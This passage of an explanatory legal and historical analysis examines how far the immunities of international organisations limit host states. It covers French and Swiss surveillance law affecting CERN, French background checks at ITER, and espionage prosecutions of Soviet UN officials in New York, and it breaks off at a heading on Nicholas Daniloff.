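French police had been reading Adlène Hicheur's e-mails for about 18 months when they arrested him. Immunity does not prevent this, because surveillance does not bring a person before a court, so there is no case in which CERN could waive immunity. The intelligence service collects the messages from a telephone company or internet provider, so no officer enters the laboratory and nobody needs the Director-General's consent.

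The person being monitored usually doesn't know either. The Swiss service carries out its targeted measures covertly and at first does not inform the person concerned, according to *Datenbeschaffungsmassnahme des NDB war rechtmässig* (2025) by the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (the Federal Administrative Court, which upheld Hicheur's entry ban). An organisation cannot protest, or go to arbitration, about a tap it doesn't know about. Immunity would matter again only if prosecutors later brought a case about an official's work.

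### Does a ban on censorship also ban listening?

Whether Switzerland and France may listen to CERN's official messages depends on how far the agreements' rules on censorship and inviolability reach.

A government that wants to listen could argue that the wording allows a tap, since the message still arrives on time and unaltered. The Swiss agreement uses the stronger word "inviolable" for CERN's buildings and archives but not for messages. Its drafters knew about telephone tapping in 1955 and could have banned it. The Swiss rule also covers only "duly authenticated" official communications, a phrase that seems to fit a stamped letter better than a physicist's e-mail. If these arguments failed, the government could still invoke the security clause.

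CERN's best reply on censorship is that reading was a large part of a wartime censor's job. Censors opened letters, noted anything useful and sent most of them on. CERN could add that a host state would gain an advantage over every other member if it read the Director-General's messages to another government about the budget.

In Switzerland, CERN can also rely on the protection of its archives. If a Swiss officer may not take a letter out of CERN's filing cabinet, it would be odd to let the officer copy the same letter on its way there. The government would answer that copying a signal in a telephone company's cable takes nothing from the archive. That answer has some force for messages in transit, but very little for mail stored on CERN's servers, which is an archive in any ordinary sense. In France, CERN can instead rely on the rule protecting official correspondence, because secretly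 reading a letter is a typical violation of it.

None of these arguments helps with private messages, which fall under national law.

### French law

France gave its intelligence services a full legal framework only in 2015. It had passed a law on telephone taps in 1991, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it twice in 1990 over taps ordered in criminal cases. The Intelligence Act of 24 July 2015 extended the rules to newer techniques and created an oversight commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR).

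A service that wants to intercept someone's messages must name one of seven purposes, which the commission lists in its anniversary volume (CNCTR (2025)):

1. national independence, territorial integrity and defence
2. major foreign policy interests, France's international commitments and the prevention of foreign interference
3. major economic, industrial and scientific interests
4. the prevention of terrorism
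5. the prevention of attacks on republican institutions and of serious collective violence
6. the prevention of organised crime
7. the prevention of the spread of weapons of mass destruction

The fourth would cover a case like Hicheur's today. The third matters more for a laboratory, and would cover a researcher suspected of passing French accelerator technology to a foreign company. It may reach further, because under *Loi 2015-912* (2015) intelligence serves both the defence and the "promotion" of the nation's fundamental interests. Read broadly, promoting French science could include finding out what foreign colleagues at a shared laboratory plan to do. The interests are France's own, and the Act does not require the service to weigh those of an international organisation.

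The CNCTR gives an opinion on the request and the Prime Minister decides. If the Prime Minister authorises a measure against the commission's advice, the case goes to the Conseil d'État, which must rule within 24 hours under the *Code de la sécurité intérieure*. The measure cannot start before the ruling unless the Prime Minister justifies urgency and orders an immediate start. The GIC, an office under the Prime Minister, has carried out telephone interceptions for the services since 1960.

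Such conflicts are rare. Over ten years the services made 835,744 requests, and the commission gave an unfavourable opinion on about 7,400 of them, less than one per cent. The share fell from 2 per cent in 2016 to 0.4 per cent in 2025. The services may have learned what the commission accepts, or the commission may have become easier to satisfy. In 2025 it had nine members and 22 staff for about 100,000 requests, so it had little time for each. On average the services watched 22,571 people a year.

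A separate law of 30 November 2015 lets the Prime Minister authorise surveillance of international communications (those sent or received abroad), including their content. At first the CNCTR was only notified and gave no prior opinion, as the government told the Assemblée nationale. According to *Amendement no DN17* (Jacques, 2021), the Prime Minister now authorises the use of this material after hearing the CNCTR, and an authorisation can cover a geographical zone, an organisation, a group or a single person. An "organisation" could on its face be an international one such as CERN, though nothing suggests that France has ever named CERN.

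A further technique, known as the algorithm, does not require a suspect. Software scans connection data (who contacted whom, and when) on the operators' networks for patterns fixed in advance. Parliament introduced it in 2015 as an experiment against terrorism and made it permanent in 2021. In 2024 it extended the technique, again as an experiment, to foreign interference and threats to national defence. In May 2026 the Sénat was considering new rules, which a June 2025 ruling by the Constitutional Council had made necessary (Sénat, 2026). A laboratory whose staff write every day to colleagues in dozens of countries, including some hostile to France, might well trigger a disproportionate number of alerts.

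### Swiss law on targeted surveillance

Switzerland's Intelligence Service Act, the *Loi fédérale sur le renseignement* (Assemblée fédérale, 2015), has been in force since September 2017 and governs the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), including its cooperation with foreign countries.

To tap a particular person's communications or secretly search their rooms, the FIS needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court. The defence minister must then clear the measure after consulting the foreign and justice ministers. The foreign ministry manages Switzerland's relations with CERN, so this consultation is the one step where someone might consider how a tap would affect the host-state agreement. The Act does not require anyone to consult CERN.

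In April 2025, more than seven years after the law took effect, the court reviewed such a measure after the event for the first time. People file few appeals against surveillance that they learn about late or never. In this case, the court found that the FIS had sufficient grounds to believe in a specific threat and rejected the appeal, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2399/2021* (2025).

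### The search of cross-border cables

The FIS can also search traffic without first choosing a person. The digital rights association Digitale Gesellschaft, which has fought this in court since 2017, describes the steps in *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026).

The FIS applies to the Federal Administrative Court and names the categories of search terms it wants to use. The court can approve an order for at most six months, with extensions of three months. Network operators must then copy their data streams to an army unit, the Cyber and Electromagnetic Actions service (CEA), which runs the search terms over them and passes the hits to the FIS. According to World Radio Switzerland's *spys slammed for wide surveillance*, a human reads a message that triggers an alert.

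Operators do not always cooperate willingly. In September 2023 the CEA gave one company 15 working days to provide information it needed for a tap, with a criminal penalty for refusal. The company went to court, according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *A-5772/2023* (2026).

The search is meant to produce information about events abroad, and the CEA must destroy purely domestic messages as soon as it recognises them. It cannot always recognise them, because a message between two people in Geneva may travel through a server in another country. In a submission to the court, Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) disputed the CEA's position that data packets normally take the shortest and most efficient route. The CEA may also pass on what it finds if this points to a concrete threat to internal security.

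The second limit bans the use of Swiss persons' details as search terms. It protects most of the staff of an ordinary Swiss company but a much smaller share of the people at CERN. The name or telephone number of an Italian or Indian physicist in Geneva can be a search term. It seems that the name of an international organisation can be one too, because the organisation is not Swiss.

### The ruling of November 2025

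In 2017 Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the FIS to stop the searches. The FIS replied in January 2018 that none of them appeared in the relevant database in connection with a search order, according to the Federal Administrative Court's judgment *A-6444/2020*. The same court dismissed their case in 2019, but the Federal Supreme Court sent it back, ruling that the risk of the service processing their data was enough to let them sue.

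On 19 November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided in their favour, for reasons set out in *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025). The court accepted that the law makes the grounds for surveillance foreseeable enough, and that an independent court approves each order. But it found that the law does not ensure that the FIS processes only relevant and accurate data, and has no safeguards for journalists' sources or for privileged messages such as those between lawyers and clients. It also found that supervision is too weak and that the people affected have no effective remedy. It concluded that the system breaches the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

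The judges let the searches continue and gave parliament five years to fix the law. The searches must end only if parliament fails to do so.

The ruling gives staff of international organisations the same protection as everyone else. Scientists and international officials are not among the examples of people whose messages need special protection. CERN could argue that its treaty entitles its official messages to the same protection as a lawyer's, and the new law would be a good place to state this.

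After the ruling, the government proposed a revision of the Intelligence Service Act in January 2026 but postponed fixing the cable search, as Swissinfo reported. In June it decided to speed up the fix and put it in a second package, with a public consultation planned for October, according to Hediger's *Umsetzung des Urteils zur Funk- und Kabelaufklärung beschleunigt*.

The first revision would extend an initial search order from six months to twelve, although the court had said the limit should stay at six. A left-wing minority in the National Council, the larger chamber, wanted to delete the cable search (Nationalrat, *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst* (2026)). The chamber instead passed the bill on 3 June 2026 by 111 votes to 40, with 21 abstentions (Bluewin, *Intelligence service law clears first hurdle* (2026)). The Council of States, the smaller chamber, backed wider powers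 in principle in September, according to the headline of Watson's *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst*.

The revision would also let the FIS analyse its databases with AI and would narrow people's right to see their files, according to WOZ's *Demonstrierende im Visier* (2026). Viktor Györffy, a lawyer who worked on the successful complaint, told the paper that no version of the cable search could comply with the constitution. The government calls the search a central instrument of Swiss security. The bill's position on the twelve months is hard to defend, since the court reasoned that nobody can judge an order properly before seeing its first results.

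Digitale Gesellschaft's *Mit langem Atem gegen die Massenüberwachung* (2026) reports that the CEA has since admitted finding "hits" for the association in a search of its stored data, and that the CEA deleted the records. The 2018 answer may still have been true, because it concerned the FIS's database and the hits were in the army's. What people are told can therefore depend heavily on which office they ask. The association still has not seen the data and is going back to court.

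### One message from Gex to Geneva

Suppose an Italian physicist who works at CERN and lives in Gex, France, e-mails a Swiss colleague in Geneva from a private account over a French internet connection.

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, may read the message if the physicist is already a target under one of the seven purposes, the Prime Minister has authorised the interception and the CNCTR has given an opinion. The message also counts as an international communication because the colleague receives it abroad, and the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, might collect it under the law of November 2015. But French law restricts using that route against people with French telephone numbers or connections, so the services would normally need the domestic authorisation for somebody living in Gex. The algorithm may register that the two were in contact.

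On the Swiss side, the message crosses the border by cable. If the CEA is copying that cable under an approved order and the message contains a search term, the FIS may receive it. The physicist's name could be a search term, but the colleague's could not. To monitor the colleague, the FIS needs the court and the defence minister to approve a targeted measure. In either case, it may pass what it learns to prosecutors without first asking an independent authority. It may also exchange information with French services, so a message that one country could not lawfully collect may still reach it from the other.

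Encryption reduces what all of them can get. Large e-mail providers encrypt most messages between their servers, so a tap on the cable often shows only that two servers were in contact. To read the text, a service then has to get it from the provider or break into one of the computers.

The message would be best protected if both people used their CERN accounts. It would travel encrypted from the house in Gex to CERN's servers and stay there until the colleague opened it. Someone intercepting the line would learn that the physicist had connected to CERN that evening. To read the text, they would have to get into the servers, where the inviolability of CERN's archives applies.

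## French background checks on people who work at ITER

France can run a background check on anyone who asks to enter ITER, the fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in Provence. Unlike interception, which gives a host state information about people who already work at a laboratory, a background check can stop someone from entering in the first place.

ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. France takes part only through the European Union, but as host state it has a power over the people on the site that no member has.

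### Why French security law applies

The members accepted this power when they signed the project's founding treaty, the ITER Agreement, in Paris on 21 November 2006. Article 14, which appears in ITER's article about its guard dogs, *Old dogs, new tricks*, requires the organisation to observe French law in several fields. Most concern permits and safety, including the handling of nuclear materials, workers' health and the environment, but the last is "protection from acts of malevolence". This covers vetting, because French law protects nuclear sites from theft and sabotage partly by checking who goes in.

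The members had good reason to agree. ITER is due to start using tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the 2030s, and an accident or attack would harm people living nearby first. France could hardly have accepted a reactor that no national regulator controlled. It made ITER an official nuclear facility in November 2012, and the site has had round-the-clock guards and controlled access since then.

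The headquarters agreement of 7 November 2007, *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l’Organisation internationale ITER*, sets out the details. Article 13 gives staff functional immunity, much as at CERN, except for traffic offences. Article 15 gives the Director-General and the principal deputy the status of heads of diplomatic missions. Under Article 16, none of these privileges reduces the duty of the organisation, its Director-General or its staff to comply with French law in the fields covered by Article 14. An official could therefore not cite immunity as grounds for objecting to a background check.

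Article 16 can also be read more narrowly. It may leave officials bound by French law without letting French courts enforce it against them, just as diplomats must obey local law although local courts cannot try them. This makes little difference to vetting, because a person without a badge can be kept off the site without going to court.

Article 17 requires ITER to cooperate with the host state's police and courts, much as CERN must. Under Article 13, ITER must also tell the French authorities whenever a staff member starts or leaves, and at least once a year send them a list of all staff and the relatives who live with them.

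An annex lets France enforce the security rules. ITER must apply French law on malevolent acts, let French authorities verify that it does so, and immediately report any event that might be connected with such an act. If France and ITER disagree about compliance, France can order corrective measures. If the disagreement is not resolved within a set time, France can impose interim measures, which in an emergency include shutting down ITER's facilities.

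The headquarters agreement has no security clause like the one in CERN's agreements, so France must rely on one of the fields listed in Article 14. France's rights at ITER are therefore narrower on paper, but they are probably more useful in practice, because the French rules on nuclear sites apply day to day. CERN and France would have to argue about what "useful measures" permits.

### From request to badge

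In October 2018, Peaucelle and Rouxel (2018), in *ITER Site access Procedure*, set out how a person gets onto the site:

1. A submitter enters the request in ITER's computer system, with the reason for access, the areas needed and the length of the stay. The submitter can be an ITER employee or work for another body involved in the project. Applicants cannot submit their own requests.
2. One or more reviewers, such as the submitter's line manager, check that the request fits the project's work and that the identity papers, visa and work permit are valid. For some areas and tasks a safety specialist reviews it too.
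3. An approver, who must be a different person from the submitter and the reviewers, accepts or rejects the request.
4. A reception office, or in some cases the security division, confirms that the others followed the procedure and issues the badge.

Under a separate rule, the French authorities may run a background check on anyone who requests access, as provided by Article L.1332-2-1 of the Defence Code. Depending on the result, ITER may attach conditions to the person's access or refuse it. ITER can also withdraw access at any time, and it informs the people concerned.

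At a workshop on insider threats in Abu Dhabi two months later, Christophe Ramu, then head of ITER's security, health and safety division, described a more routine check than the word "may" suggests. According to his slides, *ITER organization's experience ensuring the trustworthiness of individuals accessing sensitive locations* (Ramu, 2018), ITER generated a file every day with applicants' surnames, first names and birth dates and sent it to "the authority". A positive answer led to access and a negative one to rejection. The slide also has the word "phonetic" next to the names, presumably because a Chinese or Russian name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters and a search for one spelling may miss the others.

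This daily file covers many more people than the annual staff list, which includes only staff. At the time, ITER had 850 staff, 850 contractors in its offices and 2,500 workers on the construction site. The file also reaches the authorities before a person starts work, when a refusal is easiest.

Ramu's other measures for judging whether new employees were trustworthy included an eight-month probationary period, a "chaperon" for each newcomer and "close relations with police services". Staff immunity does not prevent such relations, and Article 17 of the headquarters agreement practically requires them.

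The rule on background checks was still in place in September 2020, when *Internal Regulations* (Frentz, 2020) repeated it and referred readers to the same access procedure. These appear to be the latest rules that ITER has made public. They state plainly that people whom ITER does not employ cannot rely on the privileges and immunities of its staff, a point that CERN's agreements leave uncertain. This group includes contractors and the project associates whom research institutes in the member states send to the site. The Director-General can bar them for misconduct or for breaking the rules, whereas staff members who break the rules face disciplinary proceedings.

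### The service that searches the files

Under French law, the operator of a nuclear site decides who gets access, after the state has given its opinion. A neighbouring provision on radioactive sources, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L1333-11*, shows how such a rule works. The person in charge of the nuclear activity authorises access and may ask the authorities for a security opinion. The authorities may then check the applicant's criminal record and police databases, except those used only for identification, and the applicant is told of the inquiry.

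Since July 2017 a single service, the Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN), has carried out the checks for French nuclear sites. It belongs to the gendarmerie, a military police force, and had a staff of 64 gendarmes, police officers and civilians, according to Theatrum Belli's *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans*. Ramu did not name the authority that received ITER's daily file, but it was presumably CoSSeN, since ITER is a nuclear facility and Ramu was speaking more than a year after CoSSeN took over the checks.

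Interior minister Gérard Collomb described the system to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2018 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Gérard Collomb*, 2018). Previously, some requests went through the prefectures and others through the French atomic energy commission, which consulted few files and sometimes reached inconsistent results. CoSSeN could search nine files, including the database of criminal investigations, the list of wanted persons and the list of people the state suspects of terrorist radicalisation.

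In its first eight months, CoSSeN handled 125,000 checks, a rate of nearly 190,000 a year, and gave 753 unfavourable opinions (0.6 per cent). The most common reason was regular drug use, followed by aggravated theft, fraud and serious violence. Only 15 opinions concerned radicalisation. Collomb said the service continues to monitor people after they are hired, and that some may lose their jobs as a result.

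The service that vets people in other sectors, such as police recruits and gun owners, gives negative opinions less often than CoSSeN does. Its head, Carine Vialatte, told the Assemblée nationale that it gave 508 in about 409,000 checks in 2019, or 0.12 per cent (*Audition de Mme Carine Vialatte*, 2020). This may be because CoSSeN is stricter, or because gun owners and recruits are less likely to have a record than the many subcontractors on nuclear sites.

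Vialatte also explained how a check works, and CoSSeN's method is probably similar. For ordinary police files, the software returns a yes or a no, and most checks end there because the name is in none of them. If there is a match, an analyst reads the entry and may ask the police for the case papers. For classified intelligence files, the service that holds them receives the name and the purpose of the check, searches its own records and passes on what it considers relevant. Vialatte gave the example of a person in contact with a foreign intelligence service. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, might mention the contact if the person wanted to join the police but not if they wanted a pass for a sporting event.

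At ITER, therefore, even the officials who write the opinion may see only part of the information, and the operator, which must decide, sees less than they do.

The checks are weakest on people who have recently arrived from abroad. Collomb conceded that the DGSI might not know them and called this a weak point. He said European law does not give France access to its partners' files on radicalisation. If France cannot see Germany's files, it is unlikely to see China's or India's. The checks can therefore find an old French conviction much more easily than a far worse record abroad.

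### A new law on the way

Article L.1332-2-1 is about to be replaced. A bill on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity would rewrite the whole chapter of the Defence Code that contains it, according to the committee version in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relative à la résilience des infrastructures critiques* (2025). The checks would move to a new Article L.1332-6, and operators could request them for a wider range of jobs, according to a document on the bill published by the Sénat.

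In committee, deputies also adopted *Amendement N° CS140* by Bénard and Maurel (2025), which would make the government consult the data protection authority before it issues the detailed rules, because the checks can draw on sensitive data. The National Assembly passed the bill on 17 November 2026, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026).

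ITER's members have no vote on France's background checks. Everyone seems to read Article 14 as including later changes to French law, so when France widens its checks, the wider checks apply at ITER without a new treaty. A member that objects can complain in the ITER Council but cannot amend the French Defence Code.

### The nuclear materials authorisation of July 2025

In July 2025 France authorised ITER to possess, use, transfer and import nuclear materials of Category IV or below. These materials carry little risk of helping anyone make a weapon but still need strict supervision. Laure Zingraff, ITER's nuclear security engineer, spent three years preparing the application.

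Since the authorisation, ITER has had to notify the French government three months before it moves a security post or sets up new storage for gammagraphy equipment, which uses gamma rays to look for flaws inside metal parts. The energy ministry, which oversees the authorisation, also carries out periodic inspections. ITER mentions no new background checks among the changes, so vetting seems to have continued under the existing rules.

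Still, the authorisation strengthens France's position, because ITER needs it to run the reactor and a state that grants a permit can normally suspend it. The rules will become stricter again when tritium arrives. Ramu's 2018 slides already described plans for a higher security risk, with nested zones and a rule that nobody may work alone in the innermost one. France will probably want more information about the people who enter that zone than their names and birth dates.

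### The engineer barred in 2014

A case from the French nuclear industry, unconnected with ITER, shows what a court can do about a refusal. Al Arabiya's *French court upholds nuclear ban on Muslim engineer* describes a 29-year-old engineer who worked for a subcontractor of EDF, the French electricity company. He had access to nuclear sites throughout 2012 and 2013, but in March 2014 he lost his pass to the Nogent-sur-Seine power station, south-east of Paris.

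Officials said he had links with a jihadist network and was in touch with an imam who recruited young people to fight in Iraq. His lawyer, Sefen Guez Guez, replied that there was no proof of these links and that his client had no police record. In June an appeals court lifted the ban, but when the engineer went back to work, EDF itself refused to let him in, and he had to sue again. In September a court in Châlons-en-Champagne upheld the ban, ruling that managers may keep people "undergoing a process of political and religious radicalisation" away from sensitive sites.

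The engineer therefore had a real remedy, since a court overturned the first decision. But the ruling did not get him access to the site, because the operator could make a new decision. The September court did not require a conviction or even a criminal charge. A judge reviewing such a refusal asks whether the risk justifies it, and suspicion can be enough.

Someone ITER turned away would be in a weaker position. The French court could rule against EDF because EDF is legally an ordinary company. ITER has immunity from the French courts under Article 4 of its headquarters agreement. This immunity is supposed to protect the people who work at ITER, but here it would prevent a judge from ordering ITER to let the person in, unless ITER waived it. An ITER official would have to use the organisation's own procedure for staff disputes. A contractor might try to challenge the French authorities'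 opinion instead, but the authorities could reply that it was only advice and that ITER had made the decision.

### Safety and dependence

There appears to be no public record of France or ITER refusing an ITER official site access because of a background check. The lack of a record is weak evidence that this has never happened, since ITER informs only the people concerned and Collomb's totals combine all French nuclear sites. If the national rate of 0.6 per cent applied to ITER's 850 staff in 2018, about five would have received an unfavourable opinion. The true number is probably lower, because many officials came from abroad and had no French police record, and the usual reasons for an unfavourable opinion are rare among senior engineers.

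The case for the checks is strong. ITER will hold radioactive material, and one insider could do more damage than a crowd outside the fence. The organisation has no police files, so without the French state it would have to rely on references and what applicants chose to reveal. Most unfavourable opinions concern drugs, theft, fraud or violence, which any operator of a dangerous site would want to know about. There is also no sign in the numbers that France uses the system to keep out large groups of people.

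An unfavourable French opinion is still close to a veto. ITER's Director-General could formally admit somebody against French advice, but this seems unlikely to happen often. If that person later caused harm, the Director-General would have ignored a warning from the state that licenses the reactor and can shut it down.

France could in theory abuse this veto, for example to keep out a Russian physicist during a diplomatic quarrel. Article 14 would not allow that, because a quarrel between governments is not an act of malevolence by the physicist. But the reasons for the opinion could be in a classified file that neither ITER nor Russia can read, so ITER would struggle to prove what they were. ITER could take the dispute to arbitration under Article 19, but it would probably hire somebody else long before the arbitrators ruled.

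Self-interest restrains France more effectively than the law does. France wants the project on its soil to succeed, and the six members other than the European Union would notice if their nationals kept failing the checks, though they could easily miss a single refusal.

The most useful improvement would be to let somebody outside the French government see the reasons for a refusal. The headquarters agreement already calls for a protocol on classified information about the protection of ITER's site. France and ITER could agree on a similar protocol for vetting, under which a few people with security clearance, chosen by the members, could read the file behind a contested opinion. France would keep its checks and its secrets, and the other members would no longer have to trust it on every refusal.

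## United Nations employees arrested for spying in New York

Adlène Hicheur never had functional immunity, so his case cannot show how far it protects somebody who does. Better evidence comes from the Cold War, when the FBI, the American federal police and counter-intelligence service, arrested several Soviet members of the United Nations' staff in New York for espionage. Like ordinary CERN officials, they were immune for acts that were part of their job, so American judges had to decide whether spying could be part of it.

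According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Suspicions*, Moscow had used UN posts "by the hundreds" as cover for espionage almost since the headquarters opened. The FBI made each of the arrests described here outside UN premises, so it never needed the UN's consent to enter.

### Valentin Gubitchev

Valentin Gubitchev arrived in New York in July 1946 and became a UN engineer. By 1949 he worked in the office planning the organisation's headquarters. The FBI suspected Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, of passing files to the Soviet Union. Agents tapped her telephones, arranged for her to see a decoy document and followed her on her trips to New York. On 4 March 1949 they arrested her and Gubitchev in Manhattan. The indictment accused him of trying to obtain defence documents that he knew she had taken.

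Gubitchev claimed diplomatic immunity but refused every lawyer the court offered him, so Judge Simon Rifkind took up the question himself. In *United States v. Coplon* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1949), he first said that a UN job does not make anyone a diplomat. The International Organizations Immunities Act, an American statute of 1945, protects employees of international organisations for acts "performed by them in their official capacity and falling within their functions", but Rifkind held that the offence was not such an act.

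He reached the same result under Article 105 of the UN Charter, which gives officials the immunities they need to do their work independently. He thought it clear that "unlawful espionage is not a function of the defendant". He gave little other reasoning, but noted that the General Assembly's draft convention on immunities protected ordinary officials only for official acts.

Gubitchev then hired a lawyer, who conceded that the UN agreements did not prevent the prosecution and argued instead that his client was a Soviet diplomat. The Soviet ambassador wrote to the court that Gubitchev had held the rank of third secretary continuously since April 1946. Gubitchev also had a diplomatic passport with a diplomatic visa from the American embassy in Moscow.

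In January 1950, Judge Sylvester Ryan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Gubitchev's claim to diplomatic immunity in *United States v. Coplon* (1950). The United States could give diplomatic visas to fifteen categories of people, many of whom had no immunity, and Gubitchev had never acted as a diplomat in the country. The State Department had also certified that he was not a diplomat, and Ryan held that courts must accept its word on this.

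The ambassador's letter was an odd defence for a UN official. Gubitchev had sworn when he joined the staff not to accept instructions about his work from any government. UN officials have immunity to protect that independence from government interference, yet the Soviet Union asked the court to free him because he was still an officer of its foreign ministry.

In March 1950 a jury convicted both defendants. Immunity had not protected Gubitchev, the UN official, from prosecution. Ryan sentenced him to 15 years but suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country, which he did. An appeals court later overturned Coplon's New York conviction because the FBI had arrested her without a warrant and the defence had not seen all the wiretap records.

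### Enger, Chernyayev and the Navy officer

In August 1977 an American Navy officer took a round-trip cruise from New York to Bermuda on the *Kazakhstan*, a Soviet-owned passenger ship. Events on board led to a call to a public telephone on 30 August, and by then the officer was working with the FBI.

Over the next nine months a man calling himself "Jim" phoned the officer at telephone booths in New Jersey and sent him to find hidden instructions. The officer left film of classified documents at the roadside, disguised as rubbish, and collected money in food cans. He received $3,000 in February 1978, $3,000 in March and $4,000 in May. "Jim" asked for papers on detecting submarines and later on cruise missiles, and wanted to meet the officer in Austria. The FBI recorded the calls with the officer's consent, videotaped the suspects in public places and watched who came to collect the film.

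Agents kept seeing the same three Soviet citizens. Valdik Enger was a political affairs officer in the UN Secretariat, and Rudolf Chernyayev worked in its training and examinations service. Vladimir Zinyakin was a third secretary at the Soviet mission, which represented the Soviet government at the UN.

On 20 May 1978 Zinyakin picked up an orange juice carton containing five canisters of film from a roadside in Woodbridge, New Jersey. Agents stopped him and took the carton before he got back to Enger's car. They arrested Enger and Chernyayev but not Zinyakin.

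### Why spying was not an official act

The two UN officials asked Judge Frederick Lacey to dismiss the indictment. Like Gubitchev, they did not argue that spying was part of their UN work. Their claim was that they were diplomats in fact, since they had the Soviet rank of second secretary and the UN knew it. Lacey considered functional immunity anyway, in case they had meant to raise it by stressing their job descriptions. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States v. Enger* (1978), reasons as follows:

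1. The 1945 statute protects UN employees only for acts that belong to their official functions, so the judge must know what those functions are. Erik Suy, the UN's chief lawyer, had sent descriptions. Enger's unit coordinated the work of the political department and kept in touch with regional organisations. Chernyayev's ran staff training and language examinations.
2. The charge was conspiring to obtain American defence secrets for a foreign power. Espionage was "of course" not among these functions. Nor had either man explained why UN work would take him to New Jersey so often.
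3. Article 105 of the UN Charter does not help, because it sets the same standard. Immunity goes as far as the job requires.
4. The limit is also fair to the host state. The United States does not approve every UN employee in advance, and in return most employees have immunity only for their work. Otherwise a hostile government could place intelligence officers in junior UN posts, knowing that nobody could prosecute them.
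5. General international law does not fill the gap. It gives full immunity to people who have diplomatic rank and do diplomatic work. Enger and Chernyayev worked on the UN's internal business, and a rank conferred by Moscow had no effect in an American court.

Lacey could also rely on two earlier cases about Soviet employees of the UN, *United States v. Melekh et al* (1961) and *United States v. Egorov* (1963), the latter from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. He remarked that after the Egorov ruling the defendants and their superiors could hardly complain.

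The State Department decided whether somebody was a diplomat, and the courts generally accepted its answer. The judge decided whether an act was official by comparing the charge with the person's job, and nobody asked the UN Secretary-General to rule on that question. In his letter, Suy gave the men's titles, grades and duties, and wrote that they were on special leave with full pay and remained officials. He did not claim immunity for them.

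The judge ruled on immunity before the trial, and so compared Enger's UN job with what the indictment alleged. Enger could not have gained immunity by proving that he had never touched the film, because his guilt or innocence was for the jury to decide. He would have had to show that the alleged conduct was UN work, and it is hard to see how he could have done so when that conduct involved cash in a pear tin.

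### The man who was not tried

Zinyakin had collected the film in March as well as in May. The indictment named him as a co-conspirator and stated that only his diplomatic immunity had prevented his arrest. The headline of one newspaper report, *F.B.I. charges two Russian diplomats in 'classic spy case'*, wrongly described the defendants as diplomats. They were UN officials, and of the three men only Zinyakin had diplomatic immunity.

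He had diplomatic immunity because the Soviet Union had posted him to its mission and the United States recognised him as a member. The headquarters agreement between the UN and the United States gives full diplomatic immunity to agreed members of such missions. A host state can expel a diplomat who spies, but it cannot try them unless the sending government waives immunity.

Enger and Chernyayev asked Lacey to exclude the film as evidence because agents had taken it from Zinyakin, a diplomat. Lacey agreed on 8 August but reversed himself later that month after seeing more evidence. He reasoned that the law protected a diplomat's own "goods or chattels", and that stolen defence information no more belonged to Zinyakin than a bank's money belongs to a robber. Taking Zinyakin's other possessions had violated the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations, but the two UN officials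 could not rely on his immunity.

After the arrests, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance pressed for bail, and Enger and Chernyayev went into the custody of the Soviet ambassador. A jury convicted them in October 1978, and Lacey sentenced each to 50 years in prison. They served almost none of that time before the United States sent them home in April 1979 in exchange for five Soviet dissidents.

The Heritage Foundation's *New Measures Needed to Fight Anti-U.S. Spying* lists all three men as "expelled", which leaves out the trial, the sentences and the exchange. Their legal immunities differed greatly, but within a year all three were beyond the reach of American courts.

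### Gennadi Zakharov

The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the United States had once quietly expelled such spies, but that since 1978 its policy had been to arrest and try foreign agents who lacked diplomatic immunity. The FBI had arrested Gubitchev, Melekh and Egorov long before 1978, so the change was less sharp than the report suggests. But the policy does explain the arrest of Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist at the UN's Center for Science and Technology Development.

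In 1983 Zakharov approached a computer science student at Queens College in New York and offered to pay for "research time" on robotics and computer technology. The student, code-named "Birg", told the FBI at once. For more than two years Birg, with the bureau's knowledge, sold Zakharov microfiches of unclassified material, much of it stolen from libraries.

In September 1985 Birg took a job with a company that made parts for military aircraft engines and radars, and Zakharov began asking for its documents. According to the FBI's affidavit, the two signed an agreement on a subway platform in May 1986 that Birg would supply classified data for ten years, at a price that depended on quantity and quality. On 23 August agents arrested Zakharov at a Queens subway station as he allegedly tried to buy classified information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spying Suspect Held Without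 Bail*.

The difference between the two kinds of immunity also affected when the FBI acted. Soviet officers without diplomatic immunity often recruited a source and then handed the source to a colleague who had it. The FBI feared that if it made no arrests at the first exchange of secrets, Birg's next handler would be someone it could not arrest.

The decision went to senior State Department officials, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the chairmen of the congressional intelligence committees, and the president's national security adviser approved it. That list includes nobody from the UN. Even a duty to consult the UN, like Switzerland's duty to consult CERN, would hardly have required the FBI to reveal a sting operation in advance.

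Zakharov said that he had been set up and was "just doing research" (Los Angeles Times' *Zakharov Declares He Was Set Up*). This comes closer to a claim of functional immunity than anything Gubitchev or Enger argued. A UN science officer might plausibly collect technical literature, and for most of the operation the material was unclassified. But an official gathering literature for the UN does not need stolen microfiches or a secret ten-year contract. No court ruled on the point, because Zakharov pleaded no contest, accepting punishment without admitting guilt.

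### The arrest of Nicholas Daniloff

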